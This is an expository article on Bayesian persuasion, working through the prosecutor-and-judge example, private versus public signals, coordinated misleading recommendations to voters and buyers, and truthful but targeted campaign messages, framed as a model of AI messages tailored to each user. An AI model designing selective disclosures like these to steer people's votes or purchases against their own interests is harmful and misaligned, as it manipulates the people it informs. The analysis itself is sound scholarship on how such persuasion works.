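# Private and public information disclosure: Bayesian persuasion as a model of AI messages tailored to each user

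## What is Bayesian persuasion, and how can it steer people without a false statement?

Bayesian persuasion is a theory from economics about how one party, the sender, can influence another's choices only by choosing what information they receive. The sender offers no payment, makes no threat and tells no lie. The recipients are rational and know that the sender chose their information to sway them. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) gave the theory its name and its standard example in *Bayesian Persuasion*, with courts, lobbying, advertising and political campaigns in mind. The theory is relevant to AI because a system that writes a separate message to each voter or shopper looks much like a sender who can communicate privately with each person.

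In Bayesian persuasion, a *sender* wants others to act in a certain way and chooses what information they receive. A *receiver* gets that information and then chooses an action, such as a vote or a purchase. The *state* is a fact that matters to the receiver but that she does not know. Her *prior* is the probability she gives a state before any information arrives, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. A *signal* is the message she observes, generated by a rule that sets how likely each message is in each state.

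### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The receiver is a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for either kind of mistake, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, which is her *threshold*. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3.

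When the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, she has no preference between the verdicts, and models usually assume that she then does what the sender wants. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) still treats this assumption as standard. It makes little difference to the result, since a prosecutor who aimed for a probability of 0.501 would do almost as well.

The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. He cannot change the facts, and the law requires him to report everything he finds. If he investigates nothing, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and she always acquits. If he investigates so thoroughly that no doubt remains, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty and nobody else.

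His best choice, which lies between the two, is an investigation with two possible results, *g* (pointing to guilt) and *i* (pointing to innocence). If the defendant is guilty, the result is always *g*. If the defendant is innocent, the result is *i* with probability 4/7 and *g* with probability 3/7. The judge knows these probabilities and applies Bayes' rule. The posterior probability of guilt after a result is the probability of guilt together with that result, divided by the total probability of the result.

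- Guilty and *g*: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3
- Innocent and *g*: 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3
- Any *g* at all: 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6
- Posterior after *g*: 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so she convicts
- Guilty and *i*: 0.3 × 0 = 0
- Innocent and *i*: 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4
- Posterior after *i*: 0 / 0.4 = 0, so she acquits

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. Out of every hundred defendants, she convicts all thirty who are guilty and thirty of the seventy who are innocent.

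The figure 3/7 follows from the judge's threshold of 0.5. Let *x* be the chance that an innocent defendant produces *g*. Her posterior after *g* is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*), which is at least 0.5 only if 0.7*x* is at most 0.3, so *x* can be at most 3/7. For a general prior *p* and threshold *t*, the ceiling is *p*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)*t*), or 1 if that is smaller. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) uses the term *persuasion level* for this kind of measure of how easily a receiver will do what the sender wants. At the ceiling, the receiver's total probability of saying yes is *p*/*t*, here 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

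The prosecutor can gain even though the judge understands what he is doing. Any real evidence must sometimes raise her estimate of guilt and sometimes lower it. If it rises to 0.5, she convicts, and if it falls, he is no worse off because she was going to acquit anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that in many other settings too, a sender can gain when the receiver does not already do what he wants and small changes in her belief would not change her action.

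The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. If she acquits everyone without one, she is right in 70 cases out of 100. The prosecutor's investigation leads her to correctly convict 30 defendants and correctly acquit 40, so she is still right in 70. A thorough investigation would have made her right every time. A rational receiver is never worse off on average for getting a signal, since she could always ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that where persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

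### Two constraints on the sender

The first constraint is that posteriors must average to the prior. In the courtroom example, the judge's posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which averages to her prior of 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors with this property *Bayes plausible*. The constraint holds because a judge who expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average should already have raised it.

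The prosecutor cannot win convictions in more than 60% of cases, however the investigation is designed. The judge convicts only when the posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5. If the judge convicts a share *c* of defendants, those cases contribute at least 0.5*c* to the average posterior, which is 0.3, so *c* is at most 0.6.

Bayes' rule requires only that her posteriors average to the prior. For any set of posteriors that meets this condition, some signal produces it, so the sender can start from the beliefs he wants to induce and work backwards. To find the chance of a result in a given state, he multiplies the posterior he wants for that state by how often he wants the result to occur, then divides by the prior for the state. For *g* and an innocent defendant, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before.

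The second constraint is that each receiver must find it worthwhile to follow the advice. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, call this *obedience*. Signals can be treated as recommendations. If a result leads the judge to convict, the prosecutor can label it "convict". Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that he loses nothing by using only such labels, as long as the judge is willing to obey them.

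Their example shows where a threshold comes from when one mistake is worse than the other. A firm must decide whether to invest. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. Investing earns 0.55 in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones, while staying out earns 0. Without more information, the firm stays out because investing has a negative expected payoff. A government that wants the firm to invest in either condition recommends investment with probability *G* in good conditions and *B* in bad ones. The firm's expected payoff from obeying is ½ × 0.55*G* − ½ × *B*, and it obeys only if this is not negative, so *B* can be at most 0.55*G*. The government does best by recommending investment in all good conditions and in 55% of bad ones. The firm then invests 77.5% of the time instead of never.

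Sometimes, however, the sender does best by disclosing everything or nothing. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist funds a study to influence a well-meaning politician, who can choose any policy on a continuous scale. The lobbyist does best with a fully revealing study if his preferred policy mostly tracks the truth, and with no study if it mostly reflects a fixed target. Partial disclosure is best in the courtroom example largely because the judge's choice is all or nothing, as votes and purchases often are.

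### Commitment

*Commitment* is the assumption that the sender fixes the signal rule in advance, that receivers know the rule, and that the sender follows it. The order of events is what gives it force:

1. The sender chooses a signal rule and makes it known.
2. Chance settles the state.
3. The rule generates a signal.
4. The receiver updates her belief and acts.

Bergemann and Morris stress that the sender moves before the state is settled. The sender also never needs to learn the state. For example, a doctor who orders a diagnostic test does not know the patient's condition, but the choice of test determines what the result can reveal.

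The prosecutor gets his 60% conviction rate only because he is committed to reporting the result and cannot tamper with it. If he could look at the result in private and replace an *i* with a *g*, he would do it every time. The judge would foresee this, ignore *g*, keep the estimated probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquit everyone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow list several cases in which real senders face such a restriction. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy, and a drinks company can run its taste test in public. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, add that repeated dealings can replace a formal commitment, because the sender has a reputation for credibility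 to protect. These examples don't establish whether anything comparable binds an AI system that messages millions of people.

Persuasion can also work when commitment is only partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank sometimes follows its official reporting rule and sometimes releases whatever message a political leader prefers, and the firm reading the report cannot tell which has happened. In the courtroom example, if someone randomly replaces the true result with *g* in a known share of cases, the prosecutor can compensate by making the genuine investigation stricter. He keeps his 60% conviction rate as long as that share is no more than 3/7. Above 3/7, too many innocent defendants receive a *g* whatever he does, so the posterior falls below 0.5 and convictions drop straight to zero.

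The receiver must also know the prior, and in the standard model the sender must know it too. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the requirement on the sender and studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know how common guilt is.

### Truth, lies and talk

The prosecutor says nothing false. The result *g* means that an investigation with known odds came out *g*, which it did, not that the defendant is guilty. The judge gives such a defendant a 50% chance of being guilty, which is correct, since half of such defendants are guilty. The prosecutor steered the judge earlier, by choosing an investigation that would give thirty innocent people the same result as thirty guilty ones.

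Lying is different from this kind of persuasion. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) defines lying by the accepted meanings of messages, regardless of how the audience reacts, whereas defining deception requires a model of the audience. The prosecutor would lie if he reported *g* after seeing *i*. If the judge still trusted the announced odds, he could win a conviction every time instead of at most 60% of the time. She would think each defendant she convicted was 50% likely to be guilty, but only 30% of them would be. The 60% ceiling holds only when the receiver knows the rule the sender actually follows.

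Economists use *cheap talk* for claims that a speaker can make freely and nobody can verify. It does not help the prosecutor. He wants a conviction whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so he would use any persuasive phrase in either case, and the judge would learn nothing from it. When the speaker's and listener's interests overlap more, some information gets through. According to *Cheap Talk*, an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, a biased expert can credibly pass on only noisy information, and the noise grows with the bias. Farrell and Rabin (1996) likewise argue in *Cheap Talk* that ordinary talk can be credible but does not generally work.

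A *verifiable message* must be true but may be vague or incomplete. Suppose a prosecutor knows the truth and has proof whenever the defendant is guilty. He always produces the proof when he has it, so the judge takes silence to mean innocence and convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can raise that to 60% if he can choose, openly and in advance, how much the investigation can reveal. A duty to report every result then makes little difference. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can withhold results but not fake them gets the same outcomes, as long as the receiver knows which investigation he ran. They also prove that no other form of communication with a rational receiver gives the sender more than full commitment does, so the theory's numbers are best read as upper bounds.

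### Public and private signals

With several receivers, the sender must decide who learns what. A *public signal* is observed by every receiver, each of whom knows the others observe it, while a *private signal* reaches only one receiver. In *Private Bayesian persuasion*, Arieli and Babichenko (2019) study private signals. In their model, a sender who wants a group of people to adopt a product commits to a rule that sends each person their own signal.

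Here, "private" and "public" refer only to who sees the signal. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) instead uses "private persuasion" and "public persuasion" for cases with a single receiver who already knows something. The two cases differ in whether the sender can get her to reveal what she knows.

Private signals can be correlated, because a private rule sets the probability of every *combination* of messages in each state. If the prosecutor faced two judges trying the same defendants in separate courtrooms, he could send each judge a misleading *g* for 3/7 of the innocent defendants and choose whether those errors fell on the same defendants or different ones. With a public signal, the errors always fall on the same defendants.

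A public signal is a special case of private signals, because the sender can draw one message from the public rule and send identical copies through every private channel. Receivers know the rule, so each knows that the others got the same message, and they all form the same posteriors and take the same actions as they would under the public signal. A sender with full commitment therefore never does worse with private channels than with a public one, provided each receiver's payoff depends only on the state and her own action. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, prove a broader version, in which private channels are at least as good for the sender as any other arrangement of channels, whatever the prior and the parties' preferences.

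Dughmi and Xu write the sender's problem once for public signals and once for private ones. The two versions differ only in the condition that receivers be willing to follow the advice, so any advantage of private signals must come from that difference. With a public signal, everyone sees the whole list of recommendations, so each person on the list must find the advice worth taking after every separate announcement. With private signals, a receiver sees only her own "yes", so her advice only has to be worth taking on average, over all the occasions on which she hears it. The sender can therefore mix occasions when the advice is good for her with occasions when it is bad. How much he gains from this looser condition depends on how the receivers differ and on which combinations of actions he wants.

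## When does telling each person something different beat telling everyone the same thing?

Arieli and Babichenko's model lets both of these things vary and leaves out almost everything else. There are two states, good and bad. Each receiver says yes or no, and wants to say yes only in the good state. Her payoff depends only on the state and her own action. The sender wants people to say yes in either state, though he may value some groups more than others. Everyone starts with the same prior.

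The assumption that receivers ignore one another suits a shopper choosing a kettle better than a voter, who cares who wins and therefore how others vote. Castiglioni and Gatti (2020) argue in *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* that the assumption is reasonable when there are two candidates, because a voter can never do better than to vote for the one she prefers. In the examples below, voters are *sincere*, meaning that each votes for the option that looks better given her own information.

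### How often a receiver will accept a misleading yes

The prosecutor's ceiling on misleading results now takes a separate value for each person. With a prior *p* for the good state and a threshold *t*, a receiver who always hears "yes" in the good state will still obey if she hears it in the bad state with a probability no higher than her persuasion level:

persuasion level = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *t*)/*t*], capped at 1.

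When the prior is 0.3, a receiver with a threshold of 1/2 has a persuasion level of 3/7, like the judge, and one with a threshold of 3/4 has a level of 1/7. Anyone with a threshold of 0.3 or less has a level of 1, because she would say yes without hearing anything.

Babichenko and Barman (2016), in *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, write the same formula in terms of payoffs. The factor (1 − *t*)/*t* is the receiver's gain from saying yes in the good state divided by her loss from saying yes in the bad one. A buyer who loses three times as much from a bad product as she gains from a good one therefore has a threshold of 3/4.

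Arieli and Babichenko prove that a sender with private channels loses nothing by telling everyone "yes" in the good state. He then only has to decide whom to tell "yes" in the bad state. Each person's persuasion level limits how often she can hear a misleading "yes", but the sender can freely choose which people hear it together.

### Two buyers with different thresholds

A seller has a product that is good with probability 0.3. The first buyer has a threshold of 1/2 and the second, who is warier, has a threshold of 3/4. The seller wants to sell as many units as possible. For every hundred products, the best private and public rules work like this:

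| Products | Who hears "yes" in private | Who hears "yes" in public |
|---|---|---|
| 30 good | both buyers | both buyers |
| 10 bad | both buyers | both buyers |
| 20 bad | the first buyer only | nobody |
| 40 bad | nobody | nobody |
| Units sold | 100 | 80 |

Under the private rule, the first buyer hears "yes" for 60 products, of which 30 are good, and the second hears "yes" for 40, of which 30 are good. These proportions just meet each buyer's threshold, and the seller sells an average of 1.0 units per product.

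The public rule cannot include the 20 bad products that only the first buyer purchases. If the seller announced "first buyer yes, second buyer no" only for those products, the first buyer would know that any product with this announcement was bad. The seller could make the announcement credible by also using it for some good products, but would then lose the second buyer's purchase of each of those good products.

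No other public rule sells more than 0.8 units on average. With a shared posterior of *q*, the seller sells nothing if *q* is below 1/2, one unit if *q* is at least 1/2 but below 3/4, and two units if *q* is 3/4 or more. Sales are therefore never more than 8/3 × *q*. Since posteriors average 0.3, average sales are at most 8/3 × 0.3, or 0.8.

If both buyers have a threshold of 1/2, the gap between private and public messages disappears. The seller can persuade each buyer 60% of the time, and his average sales don't depend on whether he persuades them on the same occasions, so he sells 1.2 units on average either way. The gap also shrinks when the buyers are very different, because a seller using a public message can then aim at the easier buyer and lose little. When both buyers need persuading, the gap is proportionally largest if one threshold is double the other. With thresholds of 0.4 and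 0.8, private messages sell 1.125 units on average and a public message sells 0.75.

### Three voters with the same threshold

Private messages can also help when the receivers are identical, if the sender needs to persuade only some of them. Suppose a sender wants a proposal to pass, and three sincere voters decide on it by majority. The proposal is good with probability 0.3, and each voter supports it if they believe the probability that it is good is at least 1/2.

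With a public signal, the three voters always hold the same belief and vote the same way, so the sender faces the same problem as the prosecutor and wins 60% of the time. Every bad proposal that passes gets all three votes, one more than it needs.

With private signals, the sender can mislead only two of the three voters, which is enough to pass a bad proposal. He tells all three "yes" when the proposal is good. When it is bad, he picks one of the three possible pairs, each with probability 3/14, and tells only that pair "yes". With probability 5/14, he tells nobody "yes". Each voter belongs to two of the three pairs, so she hears a misleading "yes" with probability 6/14, which equals her persuasion level of 3/7. Bad proposals now pass with probability 9/14. Since proposals are good with probability 0.3, the sender wins with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75.

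The sender can get at most 75% of proposals passed. Out of a hundred proposals, 70 are bad, and each of the three voters will accept a misleading yes on at most 30 of them. The sender can therefore get at most 90 votes for bad proposals. Each bad proposal needs two votes to pass, so he can pass 45 of them, along with the 30 good ones.

*Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) gives a general formula for the sender's best chance of winning when he needs *k* of *n* votes, *k* is at least a simple majority, and voters have a threshold of 1/2. With private signals the chance is *p*(*n* + *k*)/*k*, as long as that is below 1. With a public signal it is 2*p*, however many voters there are. If the prior *p* is 0.3, private signals give him an 80% chance with five voters and 84% with nine under simple majority. This approaches 90% as the electorate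 grows, because he then needs to mislead barely half of the voters at a time. The advantage of private signals shrinks when he needs a larger share of the votes. If he needs two-thirds of a large electorate, his chance with private signals is about 75%, and under unanimity it is 60%, the same as with a public signal.

Kerman and his co-authors give a commercial version in which a company needs five of nine potential clients to adopt its software. The prior probability that the software is good is 1/3. If it is bad, the company recommends it to five randomly chosen clients with probability 0.9 and to nobody otherwise. The company gets the five clients it needs with probability 14/15, compared with 2/3 using public reports.

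The voters lose from this as a group even though none of them votes less accurately than before. Each voter in the three-person example votes correctly on 70 proposals out of a hundred, exactly as she would if she rejected everything. But the majority gets only 55 right, because it passes the 30 good proposals and rejects only 25 of the 70 bad ones. With no information, it would have rejected all hundred and been right 70 times. A signal never makes a rational receiver's own choice worse on average, but it can make the group's decision worse. This result depends on voters being sincere, since a strategic voter would notice that her vote is pivotal only when the proposal is bad.

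### What the sender wants, and how much coordination it takes

The best pattern of misleading messages depends on how many people the sender needs to persuade. Consider again three receivers with a threshold of 1/2 and a prior of 0.3. The table gives the sender's chance of success when he needs at least one, at least two or all three of them to say yes. In the middle column, he still uses private channels and tells everyone "yes" in the good state, but in the bad state he draws each person's message separately at random.

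| Yeses needed | Private, coordinated | Private, independent | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 36% | 60% |

Private messages can do worse than a public announcement if the sender doesn't coordinate them. When the sender needs two yes votes, independent private messages do slightly worse, even though each voter receives a misleading yes exactly as often as in the coordinated scheme. The gap is much larger in a large electorate. If each voter independently receives a misleading yes with probability 3/7, about 43% of them vote yes on a bad proposal, and it almost never passes. The sender then wins little more than the 30% of cases in which the proposal is good, compared with 60% using a public signal and 90% using coordinated private ones.

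The coordination can be simple, though. On each bad proposal, the sender makes one random choice for the whole electorate, running a misleading campaign with probability just under 6/7. If he runs it, he tells each voter "yes" with an independent probability just over 1/2. Each voter still hears a misleading yes only 3/7 of the time, but those yeses now arrive together in numbers large enough to win. An AI system that only fitted each message to its reader would not do this unless someone chose the shared pattern.

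Arieli and Babichenko work out the best private scheme for three kinds of aim.

The first is a *supermodular* aim, where adding a person is worth at least as much when more people have already said yes. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* gives the example of a seller whose cost per unit falls as he produces more. Such a sender wants his successes to coincide, and Arieli and Babichenko show that he should make the misleading "yes" messages overlap as much as possible. Whenever one buyer hears "yes", everyone easier to persuade hears it too. If three buyers have persuasion levels of 1, 0.5 and 0.001, then in the bad state the first always hears "yes", the second hears it half of the time, and the third hears it one time in a thousand, only when the second does. When all the persuasion levels are equal, everyone hears the same message, so the scheme is a public signal.

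A *submodular* aim has diminishing returns: each extra person is worth no more than the one before. An example is a start-up that needs just one respected investor to sign up. If only the number of people matters, the sender should spread the misleading yeses as evenly as he can over the bad occasions, so that the number on any two of them differs by at most one. Dughmi and Xu show how large the gain from private signals can be. In their example, there are 99 identical receivers with a threshold of 1/2, the good state has a probability of 1%, and the sender needs one yes. With private signals, he tells everyone "yes" in the good state and one randomly chosen person "yes" in the bad state, and he always succeeds. With a public signal, he succeeds at most 2% of the time.

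Independent messages are a reasonable substitute for coordinated ones when the sender gains less from each additional person he persuades. Dughmi and Xu prove that with two states, telling each person "yes" independently at her persuasion level gives the sender at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible result. The same rule works for any submodular objective, meaning any objective with diminishing returns of this kind.

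The third kind of aim, a *supermajority* aim, covers voting. The sender needs at least *k* yes votes and gains nothing from fewer and nothing extra from more. Persuadable voters help only up to a point, because nobody can vote twice. Suppose two votes win and one of three voters has a persuasion level of 1, while the other two are warier, with thresholds of 3/4 and hence levels of 1/7. The sender can pass at most 2/7 of bad proposals, because every win needs at least one wary voter, and together the two can supply a misleading yes in at most 2/7 of bad cases. This is less than the 9/14 found by adding the three levels and dividing by two. The sender reaches the 2/7 limit by alternating between the wary voters. He then wins 50% of the time with private messages, compared with 40% with public ones.

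*Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) takes the general formula from Arieli and Babichenko, which repeats this reasoning for every *m* from 0 to *k* − 1. For each *m*, the formula leaves out the *m* most persuadable voters, adds up the persuasion levels of the rest, and divides the sum by *k* − *m*, the number of votes that must still come from them. The smallest result, capped at 1, is the highest probability with which the sender can win in the bad state.

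Arieli and Babichenko also use tools from cooperative game theory to derive an exact condition for a public signal to be optimal. When all the receivers have the same persuasion level, a public signal is optimal exactly when the sender can't gain by rotating the misleading yes among smaller groups, with each person hearing it as often as before. Rotating it among pairs helps a sender who needs two votes out of three, but not a sender who needs all three or a seller who cares only about the number of sales.

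If the vote must be unanimous, private signals do no better than public ones, even when voters have different thresholds. The sender can't win without the wariest voter, so private signals can't win more often than she can be persuaded. A public signal aimed at her does equally well because it also persuades everyone else. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) lists unanimity voting, along with some settings in which receivers compete with one another, among the cases where earlier work found public signals as good as private ones.

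### Seven voters that no public message can win

With more than two states, voters can disagree about which state is the good one. Private messages can then win every time in cases where a public message never would. Castiglioni and Gatti describe seven voters choosing between two candidates by majority, so the sender's candidate needs four votes. The three states, A, B and C, are equally likely. Two voters gain 1/2 from choosing the sender's candidate in state A and lose 1 from doing so in B or C. Another two have the same payoffs with B as their good state, and another two with C. The seventh voter always prefers the sender's candidate.

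With a private scheme, the sender wins every time. In each state, he recommends his candidate to the seventh voter, to the two voters who benefit in that state, and to one of the other four voters, chosen at random, which gives him four votes. A voter who benefits in A hears the recommendation every time the state is A and a quarter of the time when it is B or C. When she hears it, the probability of A is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12) = 2/3. Her expected gain from following it is 2/3 × 1/2 − 1/3 × 1 = 0, so she has no reason to disobey.

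The candidate cannot win with a public signal. The candidate needs three votes besides the seventh voter's, and these must come from at least two of the pairs. Each pair votes for the candidate only if the probability of its own state is at least 2/3. After a public signal everyone shares one posterior, and two states cannot both have a probability of at least 2/3, so at most one pair votes for the candidate.

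The result does not depend on the exact numbers. If the voters gain 0.49 instead of 0.5, the same kind of private scheme wins 98% of the time, and public signals still never win for any gain below 1.

However, a public signal can work as well as private messages even when voters disagree. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti give an example with three voters and three equally likely positions that a candidate might hold. Each voter likes a different position. She gets 1 from choosing the candidate if the position is hers, −1 if it is not, and −1/4 from choosing the opponent. With no information, all three vote for the opponent, and if they learn the candidate's position, two of them still do. The sender instead picks one of the two positions that the candidate does not hold and truthfully announces that it has been ruled out. The two voters who like the remaining positions now each think the candidate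 agrees with them with probability 1/2, which is enough to win their votes. The candidate wins every time, so private messages cannot improve the result.

The results differ because the voters in the two examples need different levels of certainty. The three voters each require a probability of only 3/8 to support the candidate, so one posterior can satisfy two of them at once. The six divided voters in the other example each require 2/3.

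### Finding the best scheme

A sender who wants to use the theory also has to compute the best rule. Forty voters can form more than a trillion groups, so he cannot simply check every list of recommendations. Computer scientists call a method *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti prove that there is an efficient method for choosing private messages in elections where a candidate needs a fixed number of votes, and also where the candidate with the most votes wins. In the first kind of election, the sender's best chance of winning in each state depends only on how often each voter hears "yes" in that state, according to the formula that sets aside the most persuadable voters. He can therefore choose those frequencies first, with a linear program of manageable size, and then work out which voters should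 hear "yes" together.

Unless P = NP, no efficient method for choosing public messages can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible chance of winning, however small the fraction. (P = NP would mean that a vast class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard all have efficient solutions.) The proof translates a puzzle known to be hard into an election. The puzzle asks whether a given number of sets can be chosen from a collection so that they have enough objects in common. Public messages have some chance of winning the election if the puzzle has a solution, and no chance if it does not. A method that guaranteed even a millionth of the best chance could therefore be used to determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

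Dughmi and Xu had already found a similar obstacle for a sender who only wants as many people as possible to say yes. In their construction, some receivers never say yes to the same announcement, so finding a good public signal amounts to finding large groups without such conflicts. They show that guaranteeing any constant fraction of the best result is NP-hard. Castiglioni and Gatti extend the contrast between private and public messages to elections decided by districts. Private messages remain easy to optimise, but sending one message per district, through local newspapers or rallies, is as hard to optimise as sending a single public message.

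These theorems apply much less to real campaigns than the contrast suggests, because they concern the worst case. Researchers built the hard elections to encode puzzles, and the number of possible states grows with the size of the problem. Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, proves that if the number of states stays fixed, a sender can find the best public signal efficiently, whatever the sender's aim. With two states, the voters' thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1 into a few intervals, and the sender only has to compare them. A campaign built around a handful of uncertain facts is closer to these cases than to the elections that encode puzzles.

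A campaign can also settle for a message that is good enough. Castiglioni and Gatti find efficient methods that come close to the best result for both district and public messages. They assume that voters will follow advice that is very slightly bad for them, and that the sender can win with slightly fewer districts than a true majority. For public messages, they also assume that the sender needs slightly fewer votes than a majority. A campaign with a comfortable lead might accept these assumptions, but one in a tight race could lose by the small margin they ignore.

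The best private messages are not always easier to compute than the best public ones. Babichenko and Barman show that when the sender's aim can be any submodular function, no efficient method can guarantee more than 63% of the best private result unless P = NP, even with only two states. Xu finds that when receivers tolerate slightly bad advice, a sender with such an aim can efficiently get close to the best public result but not, in general, to the best private one.

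The efficient private method also requires the campaign to know the prior and each voter's payoff from each candidate in every state, which are the things it would find hardest to learn. An error in these can push a voter's posterior below her threshold, and the best schemes leave most persuadable voters with no margin because they use each person's full persuasion level. A campaign with only estimates would have to mislead less often to be safe, and would win less often than the formulas predict.

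Xu gives three practical reasons why senders have used public signals instead of private ones. Writing privately to every member of a large population is too expensive or impractical, people show each other their messages, and giving people different information can look unfair. Software that writes individual messages cheaply weakens only the first reason.

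## Can a candidate win over opposed groups by telling each a different truth?

The private schemes described so far need a sender who fixes a rule in advance and follows it, often by drawing lots to decide whom to mislead. A real candidate picks his messages after he knows what he plans to do. In *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, Maria Titova shows that such a candidate can still win elections that no public campaign could win, using targeted messages that are all true.

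Campaigns were telling different groups different truths before the internet existed. In 1960 John F. Kennedy's campaign sent African American churches two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights. In 2004 George W. Bush's campaign used direct mail to tell evangelical households that he opposed gay marriage. Both candidates won. These cases don't show that tailoring won them the elections, but Titova's model describes one way it could.

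### The model

Policies lie on a line from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The status quo is at 0, and everyone knows it. A challenger knows his own policy, *x*, but the voters do not. In the examples, *x* is equally likely beforehand to be anywhere on the line.

Each voter has an ideal policy *v*. She gets −(*v* − *x*)² from voting for the challenger and −*v*² from voting for the status quo, so her gain from backing the challenger is 2*vx* − *x*². This is positive when *x* lies between 0 and 2*v*. A voter whose ideal is −0.2 therefore prefers any challenger between −0.4 and 0. Further left he is too extreme for her, and to the right of 0 he is on the wrong side. (Titova's 2025 version covers a wider family of preferences and uses this quadratic form as its example, while the 2024 version assumed it throughout.)

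The challenger cares only about winning. He can send any range or set of policies that contains his true one, so he can mislead voters by leaving information out but can't say anything false. If his policy is −0.1, he may say "between −0.5 and 0", or even "somewhere on the line", but not "between 0 and 0.5". All voters see the same message in a public campaign, while in a targeted one the challenger knows the voters' ideal policies and sends each group a message that only it sees.

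### Why a shared belief never wins both sides

Suppose a left voter and a right voter hold the same belief about the challenger's policy. Let *m* be the average policy under that belief and *s* the average of the squared policy.

1. A voter with ideal *v* expects to gain 2*vm* − *s* by backing the challenger.
2. Unless both voters are certain that the policy is exactly 0, *s* is positive, so she backs him only if 2*vm* is positive too.
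3. That requires *m* to be on the same side of 0 as her own ideal.
4. The average cannot be both negative and positive, so at most one of the two voters backs him.

If the challenger needs both groups, he can win with a public message only if his policy is exactly 0, which has probability zero. This is true whether the message is precise or vague. Vagueness works against him because, for any given average, more uncertainty makes *s* larger.

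### Two true messages

Now suppose the left voters' ideal policy is −0.2, the right voters' ideal policy is 0.4, and the challenger needs the support of both groups. He tells left voters whether his policy is in the range [−0.4, 0.2], and tells right voters whether it is in [−0.4, 0.8].

| | Left voters | Right voters |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal policy | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Policies they would back if they knew everything | −0.4 to 0 | 0 to 0.8 |
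| Message that persuades them | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Average policy, given the message | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average squared policy, given the message | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Expected gain from backing him | 0.04 − 0.04 = 0 | 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 |

Both groups are only just willing to back him. He wins when his policy falls in both ranges, between −0.4 and 0.2. This interval is 0.6 of a line of length 2, so he wins 30% of the time, compared with never under public disclosure. Titova proves that no other scheme would let him win more often, even with commitment.

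The messages work like the prosecutor's result *g*. If the voter knew the truth, she would support two thirds of the policies in each range and reject the other third. Her belief after hearing the message is correct.

Even so, whenever the challenger wins, one group has backed a candidate it would have rejected had it known his position. That group is right voters when his policy is between −0.4 and 0, and left voters when it is between 0 and 0.2. Averaged over all his victories, left voters do as well as under the status quo and right voters do 0.12 worse. Most of the policies that make the right-wing message worth believing are between 0.2 and 0.8, where the challenger loses because left voters reject him.

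### Why polarisation helps the challenger

If the right voters' ideal moves from 0.4 to 0.5, they accept the range [−0.5, 1], which reaches further left than before. The challenger would still win 30% of the time with his old message to left voters, but he can improve on it. A policy of −0.5 leaves a left voter only 0.05 worse off than the status quo, while a policy of 0.2 leaves her 0.12 worse off. He therefore adds the policies between −0.5 and −0.4 to her message and drops a few at the other end. The new range is [−0.5, 0.179], and he wins 33.96% of the time.

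More extreme voters are easier to persuade because the status quo suits them less. In the formula 2*vm* − *s*, an ideal further from 0 increases the first term, which leaves room for more policies that the voter dislikes. Titova follows this through four elections in which the left voters' ideal stays at −0.15:

| Right voters' ideal | Policies that win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 15% |
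| 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.15 | 20% |
| 0.35 | −0.35 to 0.144 | 24.7% |
| 0.50 | −0.410 to 0.110 | 26.0% |

The gains stop at 26%, because by then the challenger wins as often as he could if he needed to persuade only left voters. For left voters at −0.2, the limit is about 34.6%.

When right voters' ideal policy moves further right, the winning policies move left. Right voters become more unhappy with the status quo and take bigger risks on the challenger, which lets him offer left voters something closer to what they want. In the first example, moving the right voters' ideal from 0.4 to 0.5 raises their average loss across his victories from 0.12 to about 0.22.

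### Which elections only targeting can win

Whether targeting matters depends on which groups of voters are large enough to decide the result. Titova assumes that voters whose ideal is exactly the status quo always reject the challenger, and sorts elections into three kinds.

- **One side can decide the election alone.** The challenger can win with a public campaign aimed at that side. Suppose all left voters have an ideal of −0.3 and form a majority. He announces whether his policy is between −0.82 and 0.22 and wins 52% of the time, compared with 30% if he revealed his exact position. Targeting adds nothing here.
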